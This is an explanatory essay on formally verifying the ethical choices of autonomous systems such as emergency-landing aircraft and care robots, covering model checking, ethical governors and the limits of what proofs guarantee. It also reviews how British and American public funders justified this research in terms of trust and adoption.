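# Formal verification of ethical behaviour in autonomous systems: what it promises the public and what it can guarantee

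## Formal verification, ethical rules and the questions a proof can answer

Formal verification of ethical behaviour is the attempt to prove mathematically that a robot or software agent obeys stated ethical rules. It belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical reasoning or constraints into machines. Its methods come from computer science, where engineers use them to check circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

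One example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing with no pilot on board to choose the site. It may have an empty field within reach, or only a field with people in it, a field under power lines or a public road. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an aircraft program with four ethical principles, which they ranked by how bad it is to violate each. Harm to people is worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. A ranked list like this is an ethical policy. Dennis and Fisher used a computer to check every possible combination of available landing sites, and confirmed that the aircraft would use the public road, for instance, only when it had no empty field to land in.

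Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved that their agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". "Most ethical" means best according to the policy the designers supplied, and "available" means among the plans the software has to choose from. The theorem holds even when the agent's beliefs are false, such as when the aircraft lands on a family sitting in long grass because its sensors reported an empty field.

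The community doing this work is small. Its workshop, Formal Ethical Agents and Robots, held its third meeting in Manchester in November 2026. The programme chair, Louise Dennis, told Scallan that perhaps five people attended the first (*Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, 2026).

### Testing and proof

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a human deciding each one. The part that makes the decisions is called the agent. In the aircraft, the agent picks the landing site and an ordinary autopilot flies there. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, favour a design called a BDI agent, which programmers write in terms of explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has chosen). Despite their psychological names, these are data structures, and their advantage is that an engineer can inspect them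 to find out why the agent chose as it did.

To prove anything about an agent, someone first has to write a specification, a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system must or must not do. For example, a simplified care robot in a flat with an emergency alarm might have three modes: waiting, helping and charging. While waiting, it switches to helping if the alarm sounds and to charging if its battery is low. It returns to waiting when it has finished helping, at which point the alarm stops, or when its battery is full. The specification is that the robot must never be charging while the alarm is sounding. In temporal logic, a logic for statements about change over time, this is written G ¬(charging ∧ alarm), where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

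A programmer forgot to provide for an alarm during charging, so the robot stays where it is if an alarm goes off while it charges. A tester checks that the robot comes when the alarm goes off and that it charges when its battery runs down. A thousand repetitions don't reveal the fault, because the tester lets the battery fill each time before trying the alarm again.

Model checking, a form of formal verification that automatically searches every reachable state of a system or model, would find the mistake at once. The tool begins at the starting state, follows every possible event, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more, checking the specification in each one. Here, two steps, "battery low" and then "alarm sounds", lead to a state that breaks the rule. The tool prints those steps as a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks the specification.

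Suppose the programmer now lets the alarm interrupt charging. The robot can then reach only three states: waiting with the alarm silent, charging with the alarm silent, and helping with the alarm on. All three satisfy the specification. Alarms and low batteries can occur in infinitely many sequences, but the robot stays within these three states in all of them. Checking the three states therefore proves that the robot always satisfies the specification, which a thousand successful tests could not do.

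The proof applies only to the model, though. The repaired robot may leave the charger with an almost empty battery and stop in the hallway. The model has no state for this, so the search did not cover it.

Real systems have far more states. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recount how they developed the technique from 1981 on, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis independently in France. Their great obstacle was state explosion. A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have *m*ⁿ states in all, so twenty robots with three states each can have about 3.5 billion. In 2009 Emerson estimated that simple state-by-state enumeration could comfortably handle around a million. Larger systems need compact ways of storing many states together, or abstraction, which means leaving out detail that the engineers judge inessential. If they judge wrongly, a proof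 about the simplified model may not hold for the real system.

Testing is still useful because it can cover the motors, the cameras and the floor, which no one can describe exactly in logic. Fisher and colleagues propose testing the hardware, using mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control system, and formally verifying the agent's choices.

All of this concerns verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification. Checking that the specification is what people want and need is called validation. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* quotes the computer scientist Barry Boehm, who sums up verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" For the care robot, verification establishes that an alarm always interrupts charging. Validation would mean finding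 out whether the residents want that, given the risk of a flat battery.

### Machines that contain ethical rules

Almost any machine can do good or harm, so "ethical behaviour" must be defined more narrowly before anyone can specify it. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four cases in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent has good or bad consequences, whether or not they are intended, such as a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the account and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the situation it is in. Moor had to take his example of this kind from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots and their three laws. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality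 and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The borders between these categories are not sharp. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The classification is still used, however, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

The toy care robot is an implicit ethical agent. Its designer decided that alarms outrank charging, and nothing in the program represents the reason. The aircraft is an explicit ethical agent, since its principles are data that the program uses to compare plans. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik argue that implicit agents are clearly better where they are adequate, because people can evaluate the moral choices while they are still building the machine. Explicit ethics is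 for surroundings too unpredictable or complex for those choices to be evaluated in advance. Even then, the machine does not set its own standards of right and wrong, so, as Dennis and Fisher point out, whoever develops or deploys it is responsible for making sure that its reasoning is ethical.

Designers can give a machine its ethics from the top down, by choosing a moral theory or a set of rules and programming the machine to apply it. They can also work from the bottom up, by having the machine learn from examples, perhaps with rewards for decisions the trainers consider correct. Hybrid systems learn some of the inputs, such as how good or bad an outcome is, and apply a fixed theory to them.

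Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, doubt that designers can avoid choosing a moral theory by having a system learn ethical behaviour. Somebody still has to decide which features of a case the system considers, and a designer who records the consequences of actions but not the motives has already largely chosen a theory.

Explicit rules are easier to verify, mainly because a proof needs a logical description of the system as well as a specification, and a rule-based program is already close to being such a description. Computer scientists have been verifying symbolic programs for decades. Discrete choices also help. Fisher and colleagues explain that their kind of agent usually works with reports of whether a value has crossed a threshold, supplied by the control system beneath it, rather than with exact sensor readings. These yes-or-no facts give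 a model checker a finite space to search. In a neural network, however, the ethics is spread over many numerical weights. Charisi and colleagues conclude that this sort of formal verification needs a symbolic representation of whatever the system has learned. Existing techniques apply when a system learns rules and then writes them out explicitly.

Rules also have drawbacks, because programmers must spell out any common sense the machine will need and give each general term a single interpretation. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between symbolic and learned methods as a compromise, since symbolic methods are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. They consider how to assure autonomous systems in general an unresolved problem.

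### Five questions

The claim that someone has proved a robot ethical can run together five questions:

1. Are the rules right?
2. Does the formal version capture what the rules mean?
3. Does the program obey the formal version?
4. Do the sensors and the world match the model?
5. Do people have reason to trust the result, and do they trust it?

Formal verification in the strict sense checks whether a program obeys the formal version of its ethical rules. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot with a governor, a separate component that vets the actions a system proposes and selects or blocks them by ethical rules. They programmed the governor with Asimov's laws, which they knew to be a poor code of ethics, and proved that it followed them. They add that they had not validated whether the preferences in those laws matched the values of the people concerned. *Formal Raising* (2026), a more recent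 paper on building ethical properties into AI, notes the same limit in the aircraft work, where the agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy".

Whether the rules are right is a matter for ethics, law and politics, and many dilemmas have no agreed answer for a verifier to check against. If the designers had ranked property above people, the same method could have proved that the aircraft followed that ranking.

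Translating ethical principles into logic is a separate source of error. A computer cannot tell from the principle "do not harm people" alone whether a plan breaks it. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues give the example of an aircraft moving ten metres to the left, which may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but endangers nobody when it is in the air. Someone therefore has to define what counts as a violation in each phase of flight, and a proof that relies on a mistaken definition will not reveal the mistake.

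Expert review can catch some errors in the rules and their wording. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes interviews with academic experts about an assistive care robot's SLEEC rules, which are timed rules of behaviour that capture social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms. The interviewers asked whether each rule was understandable, complete and correct, and whether the set fitted the ethical concerns that might arise. One expert suggested splitting a rule in two to give users more autonomy. But the experts specialised in logic, verification and software engineering, so their approval is weak evidence of what the people in the robot's care would want.

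Every proof about a machine's effects also assumes a world model, a mathematical description of the environment, which may not match the real world. Fisher and colleagues hold that no such description can be exact, so they confine their guarantees to the agent's decisions. They aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They argue that we judge people in a similar way, regarding someone as acting safely if they considered all the available information and competently made the safest choice they could see. This is a reasonable standard for blame, but it is less reassuring to bystanders, because an honest mistake hurts them just as badly.

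Experiments can show how much a model differs from reality. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a robot whose task was to head off a person walking into danger. Researchers modelled the scene as a five-by-five grid and calculated the probability of a rescue. The calculated probabilities differed greatly from those measured in experiments, largely because the modelled environment was so unlike the robot's real one. Farrell and colleagues report a similar gap for a robotic arm intended to grasp space debris, where the limits of the physical hardware interfered with requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

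The last question concerns both trust and trustworthiness. Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. A proof can be evidence of trustworthiness for people able to judge it. Designers, users and regulators need different things from a proof, and Charisi and colleagues note that trust also depends on many other factors, including whether a robot merely seems experienced or benevolent. They also warn that the ethical theory easiest to implement may not be the one society trusts most. More trust is not always better. Early marketing can persuade customers to rely on a machine more than they should, with disastrous results, and society may then overreact by restricting technology that would have been useful with more time to develop.

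## What governments funded and what they said it was for

British public bodies have paid for much of the research on verifying ethical behaviour. They say it is meant to make autonomous systems trustworthy, get people to trust them, and speed up their adoption. One of these aims can be met without the others, because people may trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and a company may adopt one that its customers distrust. Announcements and calls for proposals show how funders justified the spending, but they are weak evidence of results because most of them date from before the research began.

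### The promises of 2014

In December 2014 the universities of Liverpool, Sheffield and the West of England announced Verifiable Autonomy, a £1.4 million project that would run until 2018. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes government research funds, funded the project. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Bristol Robotics Laboratory to Research, Develop and Demonstrate Verifiably 'Ethical' Robots*, Liverpool would develop the formal verification methods and Sheffield would contribute expertise in control, learning and decision-making. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which the University of the West of England runs jointly with the University of Bristol, would build and demonstrate the ethical robots.

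Alan Winfield of the Bristol laboratory said that robots would have to be "more than just safe" if people were to trust them. The laboratory had already shown that a simple robot could be "minimally ethical", and its next task was to "prove that such a robot will always act ethically". Michael Fisher, the principal investigator at Liverpool, offered "strong mathematical proof about the decisions the systems will make".

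Fisher's claim is much narrower than Winfield's, and it is close to what Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved in 2016. Proving Winfield's claim would also require showing that the robot's policy is right and its beliefs are true. Winfield was describing a goal, and also wanted to find out how useful ethical robots would be in practice. But anyone who read the announcement without a background in logic had little chance of noticing the difference between the two claims.

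Sandor Veres of Sheffield gave the example of an autonomous car that might have to choose between hitting a car that cuts across the street and braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. He wanted the onboard system to calculate the likely outcomes quickly enough to reach an acceptable decision, and expected this would make passengers and pedestrians safer.

The project's main stated goal was to make systems trustworthy. UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy* describes the aim as building systems that are "verifiably correct". The researchers expected trust and adoption to follow. The University of Liverpool team argued that autonomous systems would not be "accepted by engineers, allowed by regulators or trusted by the public" without guarantees that they work and are safe. The team planned to extend its methods to probabilities, real-time behaviour and systems that learn, and to investigate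 which ethical or legal requirements people want to verify. It would also build demonstrators to assess how effective and practical formal verification was. None of these objectives was to find out whether the public would trust a verified robot more.

### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

In 2020 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes EPSRC, began a much larger programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and put £33 million into it. The programme had a coordinating hub and six research projects, called nodes, on functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, security, trust, and verifiability.

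UKRI wrote that for society to benefit from autonomous systems, "people need to trust them". It said the systems therefore had to function as expected, and developers had to design and test them to be reliable and appropriate in their legal, ethical and social context. This assumes that good engineering will produce trust. The University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes the hub as helping to develop systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice", which treats trustworthiness and trust as separate aims.

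The *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), which the consultancy Technopolis carried out for UKRI, lists the Ministry of Defence, the Department for Transport, the culture and digital department and the national security side of the Cabinet Office as partners in the programme. It puts the cost at £33.9 million and summarises the purpose as research "to enable trust" and to ensure that systems are safe, reliable, resilient and ethical. It also calls the investment an important step to "de-risk this emerging technology". That could mean reducing the danger to the public or reducing the chance that investors lose their money, and a programme might do one without the other.

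The verifiability node was the closest to machine ethics. Mohammad Reza Mousavi led it, and its members included Fisher and Dennis. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) set themselves the goal of "justified public acceptance". They accept that fully autonomous systems remain rare partly because the technology is unreliable, but think users' lack of trust is the more fundamental obstacle.

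The researchers say that, to trust such a system, people want to know that it is reliable and that its decisions are for their benefit, a property the researchers call beneficiality. Their example is the robot in *The Terminator*, which intends to hurt people, so everyone would prefer it to be unreliable. They argue that people are more likely to trust a robot if someone can prove that it always works both beneficially and reliably, although many other issues also play a part. They support this with the long experience of software engineering, where confidence in a program has depended on how strongly it could be verified. However, engineers know what a proof covers, and members of the public may respond to one quite differently.

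The node's long-term vision was a "verified autonomy store", similar to an app store. Components for autonomous systems would be extensively verified when a developer submitted them and whenever they changed, and each would come with the evidence from its verification. Users would get trustworthy systems, and developers would get cheap components without paying to verify them again. In this plan, adoption is a by-product of trustworthiness, because reusing the evidence lowers its cost. The researchers were developing their methods on a firefighting drone and a robot arm that helps people dress.

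In February 2021 UKRI opened a further £3 million call on responsibility, for up to four projects of 30 months each. It wanted designs that would make autonomous systems ethical and legal, and let people trace who was responsible for a system's decisions and failures (UKRI, 2021). It particularly sought applicants from the social sciences, arts and humanities.

The background to this call contains all three aims. UKRI wrote that people need to trust autonomous systems and that the systems need to be "demonstrably trustworthy". It warned that unexpected harm could "compromise widespread deployment of autonomous systems in the UK". It said the programme as a whole would ultimately enable the systems to be "legitimately, and more effectively, adopted across society and industrial sectors". UKRI therefore treated trustworthiness as a condition for reaching its goal of adoption. It expected technical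 advances to produce trust only within suitable legal, organisational and social arrangements, including meaningful oversight.

### Safeguarded AI changes its aim

The largest of these sums went to a programme about safety in general. In April 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The agency wanted to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

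*Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's first director (Dalrymple, 2024), gives an example of such a guarantee: the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

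The programme also had a political aim, which was to give rival developers a reason to use the most advanced AI only inside guaranteed systems. They might find this in their interest if scientists worldwide came to agree that such systems were feasible within 15 years and could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. At launch, the programme therefore aimed to make systems trustworthy and to make proof a condition of deployment. Economic benefit was both a goal in itself and the incentive for developers to accept that condition.

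In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

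Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann records that ARIA moved the £18 million for machine learning to the programme's verification tools. She says a second reason for the change was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's new aim, according to *Funded projects*, is to demonstrate how "fleets of AI agents" could model and verify critical systems, "radically boosting societal resilience". AI agents went from being mainly the systems to be checked in 2024 to mainly doing the checking by 2026. The first application is cybersecurity, where the specification may be that an attacker cannot get through a firewall. This is easier to agree on than a specification of ethical behaviour.

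Trust and adoption still feature in the new plan. Ammann worries about useful applications of AI that "we fail to adopt because the trust is not there". She also points out that a proof has little practical value unless other people are willing to act on it. A regulator, for instance, needs good reason to believe that a company's proof applies to the system the company is selling. One strand of the programme pays social scientists and others to study how the people affected can help decide what risks are acceptable. Success would mean specifications close to "what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is validation, and the plan recognises that better proof tools cannot supply it.

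### A market for assurance

Adoption is most prominent in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a policy paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in September 2025, under the Starmer government. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. It is much broader than formal verification, but it would be an obvious commercial use for proofs.

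Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, began the foreword with economic growth. Clark wrote that Britain had to ensure that organisations develop and deploy AI responsibly to "drive adoption". Clark argued that assurance would show that AI was trustworthy, which would build confidence, encourage firms to invest and help the economy grow. The department counted 524 companies in the British assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the adoption of AI were removed.

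Independent assurance firms made up a relatively small part of this market. The department wanted more of them because they can check a developer's claims from outside, which is a sound reason. But the projection also ties the assurance industry's growth to the adoption of the products it assesses, which gives these firms some incentive to approve them, a conflict of interest similar to the one financial auditors face.

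### American military programmes

In the United States, military funders gave different reasons for supporting machine ethics. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Yale, Georgetown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to explore how to build a sense of right and wrong into robots. A decade later the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Both aims are closer to making systems trustworthy than to winning over the public or speeding up sales.

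An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, is the best argument that public spending on formal verification can pay off. Its leader, Kathleen Fisher, was later chosen to run ARIA. HACMS produced software with proofs of security properties, and Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained trial attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A funder can test security by hiring people to try to break into a system, but no equivalent test can show whether a robot's ethical policy is right.

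### Evidence or reassurance

One argument for public funding is that manufacturers have little reason to develop verification methods that their competitors can use too, and they can keep unfavourable results to themselves. Regulators need evidence that outsiders can check, and publicly funded researchers can help set the standards for it. Mousavi and colleagues report that their node helped design two standards for the engineering association IEEE, one on the transparency of autonomous systems and one on making them fail safely. Public distrust can also deprive people of useful help, for example if they refuse a robot that could safely help them dress because they lack evidence that it is safe.

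The contrary worry is that governments have already decided that they want autonomous systems in use, and fund research to make the public comfortable with that decision. Coventry University's *Trusting technology with your life*, a project on autonomous vehicles, comes close to stating this concern. Its central principle is "trust only where trust is due", and its researchers warn that nobody benefits from clever communication that raises trust "no matter what". They still expect to increase trust in these vehicles, by making them more trustworthy.

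Companies can be more direct about their aims. In May 2026, Wayve, Nissan and Uber joined an organisation for public engagement with self-driving vehicles. The University of Warwick's *Wayve, Nissan and Uber join forces with PAVE UK* (2026) gave the purpose as "to drive public trust" and support responsible deployment. Wayve and Uber planned to put autonomous vehicles on London's streets that year.

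The public funders' documents only partly support the worry. UKRI and DSIT both treat adoption as the outcome they want, and neither describes a well-founded decision to keep a system out of use as a success. ARIA's original gatekeeper differed, since it would have prevented the deployment of any system without a proof. UKRI also asked for demonstrable trustworthiness and meaningful oversight, which suggests it wanted more than publicity. The researchers have been open about the limits of their proofs.

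The greater danger is how other people use the results. They may shorten the accurate claim "proved to obey its ethical policy" to "proved ethical", which is inaccurate but makes a better headline. A company could use the shorter phrase to reassure customers even if no researcher had misled anyone.

### Whether anyone measured trust

If public trust was among the aims, a funder could have measured it before and after the research, but no published evaluation of these programmes appears to do this. UKRI did commit to evaluating Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. In the conditions of the responsibility grants, it promised to set up a monitoring and evaluation plan and required progress reports twice a year.

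The main published assessment, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), covers the whole £831 million fund, which paid for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and 33 other programmes. The evaluators consulted more than 280 people, including programme leaders, partners, advisers and government officials. They looked mainly at whether the fund had encouraged research across disciplines, responded to new opportunities and served government priorities. They also counted publications and citations. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was not among their eight detailed case studies.

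The evaluators credit the programme with one specific influence on policy: its findings informed the Department for Transport's 2025 action plan on AI. This is some evidence that officials can use the research. For the fund as a whole, the evaluators found that policy documents cited its publications more often than those from other UKRI grants, and they judged it good value for money. But they found no empirical evidence of benefits to society beyond the use of research in policy and practice. By April 2025 only five of the 34 programmes had completed a final impact evaluation, though UKRI had expected twelve. Technopolis notes that such effects should appear only after a programme ends, usually two or three years later, so their absence does not show that the research failed.

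A before-and-after survey would have been hard to interpret, because one well-publicised crash could change opinion of driverless cars more than years of work on verification. A rise in trust would also not be welcome if the systems had not improved. A more useful study would test whether people rely more on trustworthy systems than on untrustworthy ones, and whether seeing a proof helps them tell the difference.

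YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, making them the most wary of the eight nationalities in the study. This is a single reading, so it cannot show whether publicly funded research has changed public opinion.

One recent grant does fund research on public trust itself. King's College London's *School for Government awarded grant to study public trust in automated vehicles*, from September 2026, justifies the work by stating that "policymakers need robust evidence on public attitudes and expectations" as the vehicles approach their British launch. The stated purpose is to understand trust rather than increase it. The study could provide a baseline for judging later policies, but it comes almost six years too late to provide one for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems nodes.

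## Proofs that an agent follows its ethical rules

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators have proved results about two main kinds of ethical agent, an aircraft that has to choose an emergency landing site and a small laboratory robot that follows Asimov's laws. They proved that each agent breaks a rule only when its other options are at least as bad. They used the same software throughout. The Verifiable Autonomy grant paid for the robot proofs, and other EPSRC grants helped pay for the early aircraft work.

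### From agent program to proof

The researchers wrote many of their agents in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. The programmer supplies initial beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (usually a new goal or belief), a guard (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply) and a body (the steps to take). *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to eat. If it believes that it has money but no food, it goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. A Gwendolen agent repeatedly checks for new information, turns it into beliefs, selects a plan and carries out a step.

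The software is a free framework called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). It consists of a toolkit for building interpreters, the programs that run code written in an agent language, and the model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF extends Java PathFinder, an open-source tool that runs Java programs in a modified virtual machine and can go back to an earlier point in a run to try a different continuation. The framework comes with several agent languages, including Gwendolen, and is available from the project's website, Autonomy and Verification.

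AJPF searches the possible runs of the agent program itself, so nobody has to write a simplified model of a Gwendolen agent by hand and risk leaving something out. But running real code takes more time and memory than exploring an abstract model.

A verification has four steps:

1. The researchers go through the agent's program and list every piece of information that can reach it from outside, such as "there is an obstacle ahead".
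2. They replace the sensors, the control system and the rest of the world with a short program that supplies this information at random.
3. They write the property they want to prove in temporal logic, with extra operators for what the agent believes, intends and does.
4. AJPF runs the agent and follows every branch of each random choice. When a run ends or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined, the tool goes back and tries the next possibility.

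*Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of 2023 lecture slides by Dennis, illustrates the search with an agent that has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow a path if there is one. The obstacle and the path can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations, and AJPF tries them all. A tester could easily forget the case with both, in which a program with its rules in the wrong order might follow the path into the obstacle. Ten such yes-or-no facts would give 1,024 combinations each time the agent took in new information.

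Because the information arrives at random, the proof needs no theory of how the world behaves. It covers false reports as well as true ones, but what it establishes is a relation between the agent's beliefs and its choices. Fisher and his co-authors describe a robot searching for earthquake survivors, for which they proved

G (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)),

where B means "the agent believes". The robot never concludes that it can leave unless it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. A survivor under the rubble may still escape its sensors.

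Failed proofs can also reveal bugs. When the same researchers tried to prove that a satellite would always return to its path after a fault, AJPF's counterexamples exposed several. In one, a message that arrived during the recovery could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

### From Arkin's governor to the ethical aircraft

The idea of a governor came from military robotics. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Whenever an autonomous weapon's control software proposed a lethal action, Arkin's governor gathered evidence about the situation and checked it against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoed any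 action that broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. If the action passed, the governor looked for a combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that was likely to destroy the target with as little collateral damage as possible.

Arkin's team assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately "despite the fog of war", and in its case studies the team supplied the necessary information in advance. Later governors depend on similar assumptions about their inputs.

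A veto is of little help to an aircraft running out of fuel, because it has to land somewhere even if landing at any site would break a rule. In their 2013 aircraft paper, Dennis and colleagues therefore built the governor into the agent's method of choosing plans and allowed the agent to break a rule when it had no better option. They based the resulting language, ETHAN, on Gwendolen. They worked out three emergencies with help from a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

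The researchers assume that an ETHAN agent's ordinary plans are ethical, and rely on separate proofs that these plans follow the Rules of the Air, the regulations for pilots. The agent reasons about ethics only when it has no plan for its situation or has tried its plans without success. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it might violate. The agent picks the least bad plan that it has not yet tried.

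### What counts as the least bad plan

Dennis and Fisher repeat the formal definitions from the 2016 aircraft work in their 2024 paper. An ethical principle has the form Eφ, where φ is a statement such as "no person comes to harm". It means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. An ethical policy is a pair

Pol = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩,

where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks all of them, with ties allowed.

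Eφ₁ > Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is *less* serious than violating φ₂, which is easy to read backwards. The aircraft's policy is f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where f₁ is "do not harm people", f₂ "do not harm animals", f₃ "do not damage self" and f₄ "do not damage property". This is the ranking given earlier, from harm to people as the worst violation to damage to property as the mildest. The policy also contains a dummy principle that nothing can violate, ranked as milder than all the others so that the agent can compare a harmless plan with the rest.

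The 2013 paper instead assigns numbers to violations, with higher numbers for more serious ones. The text ranks a collision with a crewed aircraft as worst, at 4, and damage to the agent's own aircraft as mildest, at 1, but the program listing beside it reverses these numbers. An agent that used the listing's numbers would steer into the crewed aircraft to protect its own. The error is probably confined to the listing, since the paper reports that the agent made the right choice. But a model checker would not have caught it, because an agent that followed the reversed policy would pass every check against that policy.

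To compare two plans, the agent counts the principles each one violates at the most serious rank. The plan that violates fewer is better. If the counts are equal, the agent compares the plans at the next rank down, and so on. If the counts are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

In one of the 2013 emergencies, an aircraft's brakes fail while it is lining up for take-off, and a crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The principles forbid damage to the aircraft itself (rank 1) and collisions with airport hardware (rank 2), people (rank 3) and crewed aircraft (rank 4). The planner offers three routes:

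- Turning left would damage the aircraft and might hit the runway lights, violating principles of ranks 1 and 2.
- Turning right would damage the aircraft and might hit a member of staff, violating principles of ranks 1 and 3.
- Continuing straight ahead might hit the crewed aircraft, violating only the principle of rank 4.

Continuing violates the fewest principles, but it is the worst route because it is the only one with a violation at rank 4. Turning right is the next worst because of its violation at rank 3, so the agent turns left.

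Under this rule, no amount of minor harm can outweigh a more serious one. An aircraft would destroy any amount of property rather than put one person at risk. The rule also ignores the size of each harm, because Dennis and colleagues recorded only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. A landing that endangers one person and a landing that endangers fifty violate the same principle, so the agent treats them as equal unless someone adds a principle that distinguishes them. This simplification keeps the agent easy to verify, but few people would accept it as a complete account of what matters in a crash.

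### The landing aircraft in full

In the 2016 case, the aircraft might have up to four landing sites. Landing in an empty field violates no principle. Landing on an empty public road or in a field under power lines violates the principle about property, because it could damage infrastructure. Landing in a field with people in it violates the principle about people. Each site may or may not be available, so there are 16 possible sets of sites, 15 of which include at least one site.

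| Sites available | Number of sets | Site chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| The road, without the empty field or the power-line field | 2 | Road |
| The power-line field, without the empty field or the road | 2 | Power-line field |
| The road and the power-line field, without the empty field | 2 | Either, as they tie |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |

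Apart from the last row, the field with people may or may not also be available, and it makes no difference to the choice.

AJPF checked the agent's choice for every combination. In the notation used for the care robot, the property for the road is

G (land_on_road → ¬empty_field_available).

This holds however the agent breaks the tie between the road and the field under power lines. More detailed principles in the 2013 version of the case break the tie. Both sites still put critical infrastructure at risk, but in the field the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, so the agent chooses the road.

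No landing site in this example harms animals or violates the principle about the aircraft itself. If the designers had ranked animals below property by mistake, the agent would have made the same choices in all 15 sets and passed the same checks. Dennis and Fisher present scenarios like this as a way to find out whether the designers chose the right rules, which is closer to validation than to verification. Such scenarios are useful only to the extent that they cover the rules.

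In the 2023 slides, Dennis describes two other ways the researchers searched the aircraft's choices. In the first, AJPF assigned every combination of violated principles to anonymous plans with no content and checked that the agent always chose the least unethical one. With four principles, a plan can have any of 16 sets of violations, including none. This search tests the ranking rule itself, whatever the plans are. In the second, the plans and their consequences stayed fixed, but each plan could succeed or fail, so the agent might have to try several in turn.

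The 2013 paper reports a search of this last kind. An unknown aircraft is approaching head-on. The agent has already turned right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder is still on a collision course. The planner offers three plans: turning left, which breaks the right-turn rule; returning to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft; and an emergency landing, which carries that risk and two others. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point. The researchers proved four properties, one for each principle, which together mean that if the agent's chosen plan violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. For each property, AJPF explored 54 states in 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

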